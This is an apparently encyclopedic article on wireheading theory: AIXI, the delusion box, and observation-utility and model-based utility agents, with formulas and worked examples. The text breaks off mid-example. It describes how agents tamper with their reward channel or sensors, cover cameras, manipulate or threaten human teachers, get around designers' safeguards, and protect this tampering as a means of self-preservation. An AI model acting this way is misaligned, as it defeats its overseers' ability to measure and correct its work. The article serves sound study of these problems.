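# Observation-Utility and Model-Based Utility Agents as Alternatives to Reward Maximizers

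## Why was a reward-maximizing agent expected to tamper with its reward?

Observation-utility agents and model-based utility agents are theoretical designs for artificial agents that choose actions by a scoring rule of their own. An ordinary reinforcement learner instead tries to maximize a reward, which is a number it receives from outside. Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximizer in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then score what it finds in the model. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward but treated it as evidence about what is worth pursuing.

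All of them had the same failure in mind, which Everitt and Hutter illustrate with chess. An agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and -1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but one that is intelligent enough notices that it can modify its sensors to always report 1, however the game goes. This is usually called wireheading, an allusion to experiments from the 1950s. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* describes how James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever or spin a wheel to send electric current into their own brains.

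Whether a reward maximizer really would do this depends on what "reward maximizer" means, so the definition comes first.

### The agent, the environment and the reward

The theory describes an agent as a system that exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends out an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. Rewards can be very sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 or -1 at the end of a game and 0 at all other times. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is called the interaction history, and it is the only information the agent has.

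A reward-maximizing agent receives its reward as part of its perceptual input. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts from a single input per cycle and splits it into a regular part and a reward part. He includes the reward part because, he says, humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The reward stands in for their approval, but because it is a percept, anything that can alter the agent's percepts can alter the reward.

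A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses actions to maximize its expected total reward, which is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability. For example, an action with a 90 percent chance of earning 1 and a 10 percent chance of earning nothing has an expected reward of 0.9, so a reward maximizer prefers it to a guaranteed reward of 0.8.

### AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer

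Hutter's AIXI is this idea carried to its limit. It assumes nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. Its whole behavior fits in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, which runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum is over every program whose output matches the sequence under consideration. Since the early part of that sequence has already happened, the sum excludes any program that contradicts the history, which is how AIXI learns. Each remaining program has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is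 its length in bits, so simple explanations of the past dominate the sum. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.

The bracket $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$ is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle $m$, the agent's last. The sums over $o$ and $r$ average this total over the observations and rewards the environment might send back. The maximizations pick the best action at each step, and they alternate with the sums because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action to take now.

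No computer can run AIXI's rule, because the sum over all programs is incomputable, but AIXI is useful as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the standard result that no other agent can achieve a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. That made AIXI a good test case for reward tampering, because if it tampers, the fault must lie in what it maximizes rather than in poor learning.

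The formula also has no term for chess or for the people handing out the points. *Embedded Agency* (2019) imagines that AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like. As long as only the programmers have pressed the button, two programs fit the agent's past: one in which reward arrives when the programmers approve, and one in which it arrives when anyone presses the button. The programs predict different results if the agent presses the button itself, and the second correctly predicts that it would receive reward.

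In 2003, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that where no manipulable humans are involved, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He expected AIXI to resist doing this, much as most people stay off hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help its long-term survival. In 2012, he still answered "Likely no" to the question of whether AIXI would drug itself, again because the long-term reward would be small, but he cited a paper that had argued otherwise. His answer depends on tampering reducing the agent's later reward.

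### Reward and utility

Hutter's 2003 paper defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards, but the later designs depend on distinguishing utility from reward. A reward is a number the agent receives, while a utility function is a rule the agent itself uses to score an interaction history or a state of the world.

Everitt and Hutter put the two side by side for an agent that acts only once. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability, by the agent's own lights, that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and let $R(s)$ be the reward it expects to see in that state, averaged over the rewards that might turn up there. The reward agent picks the action with the highest

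$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,R(s),$$

and the utility agent picks the action with the highest

$$V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

In the first expression, the state matters only through the reward it makes likely, so a state in which the sensor has jammed at 1 is as good as a won game and better than a game the agent might lose. The second expression does not include the reward, so a jammed sensor is worth whatever $u$ assigns to the position on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

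An agent with its own utility function can still wirehead, and the paper to which Hutter had referred his readers contains an example.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a setting in which an agent can tamper with its inputs at no cost. They divide the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, where the task is. Between that world and the agent sits a device they call the delusion box. In each cycle the inner environment emits an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies some function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives

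$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent supplies the function through its actions. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action that goes through to the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything along unchanged. The inner environment cannot inspect the program. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts and has to discover this by exploring.

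The box stands for anything within a capable agent's reach that lies between the world and the agent's inputs. Ring and Orseau give the example of the hardware that delivers the reward. Later work makes finer distinctions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, treats wireheading as interference with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output.

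Ring and Orseau then place four agents in front of the box. All four plan in the same way. After a history $h$, an agent values its prospects by

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the history as it stands, $w$ is a weight that fixes how much each future step counts, and $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the probability the agent gives to observation $o$ after taking action $a$. The value of a history is thus its present score plus the expected value of the best continuation. With a reward for $u$ and AIXI's simplicity weights for $\rho$, the agent is AIXI. The four agents differ in $u$ and $w$ and in nothing else.

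### The reward-seeking agent

For the reward-seeking agent, $u(h)$ is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Whether it prefers this to earning reward without the box depends on how sure it is that the box exists.

Let $p$ be its probability that there is a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box yields 1 per step if the box is there. Ring and Orseau assume the worst about the other case and count a failed attempt as worth nothing, so the value of trying is at least $p$. For abstaining they assume the best. If there is a box, the agent earns $\bar r$ by honest work, and if there is none, they credit it with the maximum of 1. The value of abstaining is then at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$. Trying wins when

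$$p>p\bar r+1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns half the maximum, $\bar r=0.5$, will use the box once it is more than about 67 percent sure of it. One that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91 percent sure.

These figures are upper limits because both assumptions favor honesty. Ring and Orseau accordingly write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. If a world without a box also paid only $\bar r$, the condition would fall to $p>\bar r$. If a failed attempt lost no reward, because the other half of the action still took effect in the world, any probability above zero would be enough. Giving the agent more reward raises the threshold, but this does not help for long if $p$ can climb toward 1.

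Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored enough for $p$ to be high enough for their argument to work. This is the weakest step in the reasoning. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, points to an earlier result of Orseau's that AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee the best long-run performance, and an agent that stops exploring too soon might never find the box. But an agent with a good general model of the world might not need to find it by exploring, because it could work out that its reward passes through a particular piece of hardware without ever having touched it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this possibility about AI systems whose overseers watched them closely in training.

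Once the box outputs a constant 1, no action in the inner environment affects the agent's total reward, so all of these actions are tied. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties in alphabetical order, which means a chess-playing agent of this type would keep making whichever move came first in that order.

Hutter's comparison with drugs fails here because the reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward part of its input. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so unlike a human addict, it keeps its ability to reason and its view of the world, and has no decline to avoid. Ring and Orseau discuss mortality in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward seeker with a box acts just like an agent whose only task is to survive, so protecting its own future includes protecting its use of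 the box.

Aslanides' thesis includes a small working example, using AIXI-style agents scaled down to run in a web browser. One agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. A second tile alters the agent so that every later percept is maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally while the second tile is more than six steps away, but as soon as that tile comes within range, it gives up the search and heads straight for it. This is more a demonstration than a discovery, since the planner could already foresee what the tile would do, but it confirms that the definition has the consequence Ring and Orseau drew from it.

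They call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. Hibbard, who accepts the conclusion, agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs". He adds that they do not depend on anything peculiar to AIXI, since $\rho$ can be any way of assigning probabilities to histories. The arguments do assume that the agent plans for reward, comparing futures by how much reward each contains. Whether training a neural network with rewards produces such a planner is a separate, empirical question.

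### Three agents without a reward

The goal-seeking agent has its own utility function instead of receiving a reward, but it uses the box too. Its utility is 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The weight on that utility halves with each step of delay, so the agent prefers to reach its goal sooner.

Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that counts as reaching the goal has length $n$, and achieving the goal in the world takes $l$ actions. With the box, the agent can feed itself the right observations directly, for a value of at least $p\cdot2^{-n}$. Without it, the value is at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore prefers the box once $p>2^{\,n-l}$. If $n=3$ and $l=10$, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1 percent. With these numbers, the goal seeker uses the box on far weaker evidence than the reward seeker needed. The threshold falls further if achieving the goal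 takes more actions.

Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the observations only, $u(h)=g(o_1,\ldots,o_{|h|})$. A history in which the agent built a house and saw it therefore gets the same score as one in which the box played back pictures of a house, because both contain the same observations. The agent's actions differ, since in the second history they include sending the program to the box, but $g$ does not depend on actions. Moving the scoring rule inside the agent is therefore not enough if the rule uses only observations.

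The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of its remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, so the number of mistakes it makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's initial probability. If the true environment started with a probability of $2^{-100}$, the agent would make about 100 mistakes. The much broader hypothesis that there is a delusion box of some kind might start at $2^{-10}$ and require only about 10. The agent therefore becomes convinced that the box exists long before it understands the world behind it. It then programs the box to emit something monotonous, which it predicts perfectly. Unlike the reward seeker, both this agent and the goal seeker must replace their observations to get their utility, so they can no longer see the real environment.

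Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, or at least does not use it consistently. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, which rises as its history becomes less probable under its prior beliefs, so it does best with inputs that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few. Once it learns that its world contains a box, everything still unknown lies in the inner environment, behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealized version that plans with knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

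They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Few later theorists took that route. Hibbard objects that a knowledge seeker's utility function is very specialized, while people will want agents for all sorts of purposes. Knowledge seekers can also be distracted. In Aslanides' experiments, two that looked for unpredictable inputs stopped exploring when they found a source of random noise, because the noise never became predictable. A third, which measured how much it had actually learned, kept exploring.

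### What should the agent maximize instead?

Giving the agent a low reward whenever it touches its own sensors would not deter tampering, because the penalty has to arrive through the channel that the agent would control by then. The box can turn a 0 into a 1 as easily as a 0.5. Better locks and closer supervision make tampering harder but no less valuable to the agent, and they set the designers against an agent that gains by getting around them. *Embedded Agency* describes the same pattern, in which the designer tries one strategy after another and the agent works against each.

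Dewey drew the more radical conclusion in 2011. He argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that people do not have this goal. If he is right, the expression that the agent maximizes has to change. AIXI's planning can stay as it is, with its candidate programs and its alternation of averages and maxima, but a utility function has to replace the sum of rewards $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$. The goal-seeking agent shows that not just any utility function will do.

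## What is an observation-utility maximizer?

An observation-utility maximizer is an agent that scores whole interaction histories with a fixed utility function and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, presented at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine more intelligent than its designers would repeatedly improve itself. How people fared afterward would depend on the machine's goals, so Dewey asked what goal a reinforcement learner would have.

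### Dewey's case against reward

In Hutter's theory, an agent is a mathematical function from histories to actions. Dewey was concerned with machines in the real world, so he also defined an agent implementation, a physical structure that computes such a function unless something in its environment alters it. The environment can affect AIXI only through its inputs, but an implementation has physical parts, and the agent's actions can affect both those parts and the equipment that delivers the reward.

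Dewey argued that reward is the only thing a reinforcement learner pursues for its own sake. Designers can arrange for useful work to bring reward, but the agent has no reason to keep doing that work if it finds an easier or more certain source of reward.

The conflict gets worse as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it finds more sources of reward and gets better at removing obstacles, including any that its designers put in its way. Dewey concluded that such systems "will often work at cross-purposes to us".

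Hay (2005) had made much the same case in *Optimal Agents*. He pointed out that designers judge an agent by what it achieves, not by how much reward it receives. Reward leads to achievement only if something in the environment, such as a person who controls the reward, ties it firmly to what the designers care about. If the tie is imperfect, the designers face what Hay called the genie problem, "you get what you wish for". He also disliked the usual comparison with teaching a child through reward and punishment. He said that controlling an agent through reward was closer to controlling a drug addict's supply, though it was not really like either.

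### The formula

With a utility function in place of AIXI's sum of rewards, Dewey's agent follows the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,U(a_1o_1..a_mo_m)\;P(o_k..o_m\mid a_1o_1..a_{k-1}o_{k-1},\,a_k..a_m)$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, not the Turing machine in AIXI's formula. $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to future observations, given its history and the actions it might take. AIXI's sum over programs is one way to calculate $P$, but Dewey left the choice open. The sums and maximizations work as they do in AIXI.

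The observations no longer need to contain a reward. If they do contain one, a designer can still set $U$ to $r_1+\cdots+r_m$, which makes the agent a reward maximizer again.

Dewey cites Hay, whose agent plans in the same way. Hay explains more fully where the score comes from. A utility function $u$ scores an "effect", $e$, which is whatever the designer cares about, such as the temperature of a room over time. In one of his examples, a robot looking for a pet values a turtle at 10, a cat at 5, nothing at 0 and a spider at -10. One action finds a turtle 60 percent of the time and a spider otherwise, for an expected utility of 2. Another finds a cat 80 percent of the time, nothing 15 percent of the time and a spider 5 percent of the time, for an expected utility of 3.5, so the robot takes the second action.

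In general, the agent cannot observe the effect directly and has to infer it from its history $h$. Hay therefore scores a history by

$$U(h)=\sum_{e}u(e)\,P(e\mid h).$$

The term $P(e\mid h)$ is harder to get right than a prediction of the next observation. An agent can check that prediction one step later and learn from its error. Hay noted that the agent generally cannot check its beliefs about $e$ this way, because it never has direct access to $e$. A reward maximizer avoids this difficulty because its $e$ is the sequence of rewards, which its own history contains.

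### Why covering the camera should not pay

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its utility depended only on observations. Dewey's $U$ also depends on actions. If the agent tampers with a sensor, the history includes that action, so a well-designed $U$ can discount the readings that follow.

Suppose a robot has one chance to clean a room, and a camera shows it the result. If it cleans, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the camera reports the outcome correctly. Alternatively, it can tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens. The camera then always reads "clean", but the room is clean only with probability 0.1, because someone else might happen to tidy it. There are three possible histories:

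| Action and reading | Probability, given the action | Reward, or count of "clean" readings | Estimate that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room, "clean" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the room, "dirty" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera, "clean" | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A reward maximizer that gets 1 for each "clean" reading compares 0.8 for cleaning the room with 1 for covering the camera, so it covers the camera. An observation-utility maximizer that uses the last column for $U$ compares 0.8 with 0.1, so it cleans the room. But if its $U$ only counts "clean" readings, it compares 0.8 with 1 and covers the camera, like the reward maximizer.

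The last column works because of a basic rule of probability. If $U$ is the probability that the room is clean given the history, then averaging it over the possible readings gives

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(\text{clean}\mid a,o)=P(\text{clean}\mid a).$$

The agent compares actions by how likely each is to leave the room clean, not by the readings each would produce. Faking a reading does not help, because an agent that knows the reading is fake learns nothing from it.

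The two versions of $U$ differ only in the number 0.1, and the planning formula is the same for both, so the protection comes from $U$. To arrive at 0.1, $U$ has to account for how cameras work, how a photograph over the lens affects them, and how often someone else tidies the room. Dewey's agent needs this inference about the world in $U$ from the start.

That inference does not have to be exact. The robot will choose cleaning as long as $U$ gives the third history less than 0.8, so an estimate of 0.3 would be low enough. But a capable robot could get a "clean" reading in many ways, such as pushing the mess out of view, dimming the lights or persuading someone to move the camera. It would compare them all, and if $U$ overrated even one of them enough, the robot would choose it over cleaning. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected to utility functions over histories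 for this reason. He granted that $U$ could penalize actions that look like tampering, but he expected the agent to exploit any flaw in the penalties, so they would have to be perfect.

The history also contains only the commands the agent sent, not their effects on the world. If a visitor covers the camera, $U$ can account for this only through the observations. Two histories with the same actions and observations get the same score even if the room is clean in one and filthy in the other.

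Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, gives an example in which $U$ treats sensor readings as accurate. A machine meant to cool the planet is told to minimize the readings of a set of thermometers. It may find that the best method is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Hay's simplest example, a thermostat, also assumes that the reading always equals the room's temperature. This assumption is reasonable for a device that can only switch a heater on and off, but not for one that can reach its own thermometer.

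*Embedded Agency* gives a more optimistic account of the change of formula. In its example, the designers put the source of reward inside the agent, as a box that evaluates what is happening. An agent that tries to get high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also evaluates any plan to hack it and gives that plan a low score. *Embedded Agency* says the wireheading problem then "vanishes", although the problem of specifying $U$ remains. This is right about attacks on the box, but the photograph does not alter the box. In Dewey's formula, the box evaluates histories, so a box that treats "clean" readings as accurate will give a high score to covering the camera.

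Dewey pointed out in a draft of his paper that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer, which is a more general reason not to rely on the formula. For any agent $A$, let $U$ be 1 for histories in which every action is the one $A$ would have taken, and 0 for all others. An agent that maximizes this $U$ behaves exactly like $A$. One reader complained that the construction just uses $A$ to simulate itself and attaches a utility of 1 to whatever it does. That complaint is fair if the aim is to explain $A$'s behavior, but the construction is still valid. If $A$ is a reward maximizer that covers its camera, the corresponding observation-utility maximizer will cover its camera too.

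### Early objections

The draft was online by April 2011. Tim Tyler, who had a website about machine intelligence, called the paper one of the most important he had come across lately, but did not think the observation-utility maximizer was new. He said it was the same as a design he had already published, and that only Dewey's value learners, which are uncertain about the right utility function, went further. Hay's talk supports his view that the idea was not new, since it contains the main idea and predates the paper by six years.

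Tyler also disliked the name. He thought people would confuse it with "expected utility maximizer", and that the stress on observation wrongly suggested that an agent might be able to maximize something unobserved. He also thought the utility function should be able to depend on the agent's internal state as well as its inputs. The name is also misleading because, in the camera example, the action reveals the tampering rather than the observation.

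In a newsgroup thread about *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch argued that an observation-utility maximizer becomes a reward maximizer as soon as someone builds it. Some hardware has to calculate the utility, so the machine is two machines, Welch said. One calculates a number, and the other picks actions to make that number as high as possible, which gives it a reason to tamper with the first. Tyler partly agreed. He thought such designs would probably wirehead unless their builders took special care, but he did not accept that all of them would.

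Dewey replied that his agent judges possible futures by the utility function it has now, including futures in which that function has changed. It does not try to maximize the number its hardware will produce tomorrow. On this account, Welch's second machine is a different agent with a different goal. But Welch is still right that the calculation takes place in physical hardware, as Dewey's own definition of an implementation implies.

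Hibbard put a similar objection mathematically. If every reward is zero except the last, and the last is defined as the expected utility of the history, then a reward maximizer acts just like Dewey's agent. Dewey answered that in reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment as part of an observation, so nobody can simply define it as something else. The dispute was partly about words, and *Embedded Agency* notes that some authors count observation-utility agents as reinforcement learners in a broader sense. For tampering, the important difference is whether the agent receives the number it maximizes as an input or calculates it from a history it predicts. Hibbard's objection did not lead him to defend reward, and by November he was citing Dewey's argument against it.

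Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed the same replacement for AIXI's reward, but wrote that saying a designer can "just define" a utility function skips the very hard question of how to recognize and describe the patterns in the universe that people value. Heinisch considered defining a utility function strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the designer has to know the function ahead of time. The article also calls the approach strictly safer, which is an overstatement, because a designer can always set $U$ to the sum of rewards, and the resulting agent is no safer than AIXI.

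### Which utility functions can AIXI have?

Dewey's formula is straightforward if the agent has a last cycle and every environment it considers keeps responding until then. But some of AIXI's candidate environments stop responding. A program might output three observations and then run forever without producing a fourth. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI cannot leave them out, and the probabilities of its next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out what this missing probability means for an agent with a general utility function in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

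The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. A reward maximizer that dies keeps the reward it has collected and gets no more. A utility function over complete histories has no such running total, so a designer who accepts this interpretation must also assign utilities to histories that end early. For the cleaning robot, this means deciding how good it is to stop working before the camera has shown anything. The choice can have drastic effects. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents with only negative rewards were suicidal, because death ended their losses.

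Wyeth and Hutter suggest another interpretation, in which the history continues but the agent has no idea how. Its beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The agent values each policy under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that policy. This value can be computed with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1.

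One of their examples can be used to compare the two interpretations. At each step, an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The first payment has a weight of one half, the second a weight of one quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the interaction is death, always taking the risk is worth

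$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3},$$

so the agent plays safe. If the end is mere ignorance, the agent assumes that it will receive the lowest possible payment from then on. There is no payment of 0 in this example, so the lowest is 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

The disagreement disappears when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that their pessimistic value equals AIXI's ordinary value in this case.

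They also show that a best policy exists as long as $U$ is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its score to any desired precision. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets $1-1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing one step later always scores higher, so no policy is best. Mennen had used nearly the same example in 2012. The condition also excludes unbounded utility functions. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, had already shown that such functions can leave the expected utility undefined for an agent that considers every computable environment.

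The agent is still not computable, but the pessimistic version has a small advantage. If a program can approximate $U$ from below, with estimates that only rise, then a program can do the same for the value of the best policy. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance, and they mention other ways of handling the missing probability that they have yet to explore.

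Their results do not help a designer choose $U$. Both utility functions for the cleaning robot depend on only one step, so both are continuous and each has a best policy. The best policy for the one that counts "clean" readings is to cover the camera. Wyeth, in a post about the paper titled *AIXI with general utility functions*, doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down, and adds that the paper does not address that problem directly.

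## How does a model-based utility function work?

A model-based utility function scores the environment's probable states, which the agent infers using a learned model, instead of scoring the agent's sensor readings. In the camera example, the designer had to put the estimate of 0.1 for a covered lens into the utility function, but an agent of Hibbard's type calculates that number from what it has learned about cameras and rooms.

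Hibbard got the idea for his 2012 paper in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* by thinking about his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness, and he judged it from his mental picture of the house, not from anything he could see. He also noted that the false observations he gets from a film on television don't mislead him, because he uses them to update his idea of a make-believe world.

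### Choosing a model

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only one, but that program can include random choices, so it can describe an environment that nobody could predict exactly. After a history $h$, the agent adopts the program

$$\lambda(h):=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$, given the agent's actions, would produce the observations in $h$. The other factor, $\rho(q)=2^{-|q|}$, is the program's prior probability, which favors short programs as AIXI's weights do. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the largest product of these two factors is the most probable given the history.

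Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then $P(h\mid q)=0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. A program that lists these three observations has a $P(h\mid q)$ of 1, but it is usually longer, and it scores lower overall if it is more than about three bits longer. As the history grows, the list needs roughly one more bit for every observation. The random program stays the same length, and its fit worsens by only about 0.72 bits per observation on average, so it eventually scores higher.

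Hibbard wrote in the 2012 article that there was no known algorithm for finding the best program. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* gave one for programs with finite memory. A program that just lists the history reproduces it with certainty, so a longer program cannot beat it, and the agent only has to search programs up to that length. The model is therefore computable, but the search is infeasible in practice because the number of candidates doubles with each added bit of length.

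### Scoring hidden states

As the chosen program $q_0$ runs, it passes through internal states that the agent does not observe. Let $z$ be one possible history of those states. The designer's utility function $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ scores the combination of $h$ and $z$, and the agent averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h):=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

This has the same form as Hay's formula, with hidden states in place of effects. Hibbard adds a learned model from which the agent can calculate the probabilities.

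Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, spells out that calculation. The probability of a hidden history $z$ is proportional to the probability of $z$ given the agent's actions, multiplied by the probability of the agent's observations given $z$ and those actions. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned that a covered camera always reads "clean", and that the room will be clean with probability 0.1 if the robot does not clean it. After covering the camera and reading "clean", it calculates

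$$P(\text{clean}\mid\text{covered, ``clean''})=\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times1}=0.1.$$

The reading was certain whether or not the room was clean, so it does not change the estimate. If the robot cleans the room and leaves the lens uncovered, a "clean" reading is possible only when the room is clean, and the same calculation gives 1.

Hibbard stresses that the score, as in Dewey's design, has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent uses its actions both to learn its model and to infer the hidden states. Without them, it could not account for plans that would blind it. He therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau, whose goal-seeking agent had a utility function that used only observations.

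The 2012 article does not make clear which model the agent uses to score an imagined future. If it scored each future with the model that best explained that future, it might choose to feed itself observations that supported a model in which utility is high. In the 2015 book, Hibbard rules this out by having the agent fix its model using the history so far and interpret every future with that model. Since the present model already includes the delusion box, the agent treats any observation it plans to fake as fake.

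### The training period

At first the agent has no model, so it has no hidden states to score. Until some time step $M$, it follows a training utility function that rewards learning about the environment. It then switches to its mature, model-based utility function if the designer's descriptions match something in the learned model. Hibbard suggests using $-\rho(h)$, the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, for training.

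Designers might choose $M$ from experience with similar environments, or the agent might set it based on how well its model predicts. In many real settings, Hibbard wants the agent to keep learning after the switch, either combining the two utility functions or alternating between them.

A powerful agent in training could do a lot of damage, since its training function gives weight only to learning. Hibbard later proposed that such a system should only build the model and never act. It would learn by watching many separate agents of human-level ability interact with people. The proposal assumes that these agents are safe, so it requires some safe AI to exist already.

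### A guessing game with a delusion box

Hibbard supports his design with two small examples. The simpler one is a guessing game about a variable $s$. Two other variables, $r$ and $v$, form a counter that restarts every four steps. Once per cycle, $s$ becomes true or false at random, with equal probability, and it keeps that value for the other three steps.

At each step the agent sets three variables of its own. The first, $a$, is its guess about the next value of $s$. The second, $b$, turns the delusion box on or off, and the third, $c$, is what the box shows when it is on. The agent's observation $o$ and its utility are

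$$o_t=\begin{cases}c_t&\text{if } b_t \text{ is true}\\ s_t&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad u=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } a_{t-1}=s_t\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

During training, the agent has to discover that $s$ and $o$ are different. It can do this by turning the box on for a step or two, showing itself the opposite value, and then turning the box off. The old value of $s$ then comes back. Something other than $o$ must have stored it while the box was on, so the model needs a separate variable for it.

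After the switch to the mature utility function, the agent compares a future in which the box stays off with one in which it stays on:

| Step in the cycle | What happens to $s$ | Chance of a correct guess, box off | Chance of a correct guess, box on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New random value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
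| Average | | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average utility of $3.5/4=0.875$. With the box always on, it soon knows nothing about $s$ and its average falls to 0.5, so the agent leaves the box off.

If the utility function compared the guess with $o$ instead of $s$, the agent would choose the box. It could set $c$ to match its previous guess and get a utility of 1 at every step.

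The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value of $s$ before it guesses the next one. In the framework at the start of Hibbard's article, the agent acts first in each step and observes afterward, so it would have to guess two steps ahead. It could then be sure of only two guesses in four, for an average of 0.75. That is still well above 0.5, so the conclusion holds.

### A variable the agent never sees

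In the other example, the agent must match a variable that it can never observe. The environment again has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. With probability 0.99, $s$ becomes true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, and $v$ copies the previous value of $r$. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ unless it turns on the box, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches $r$.

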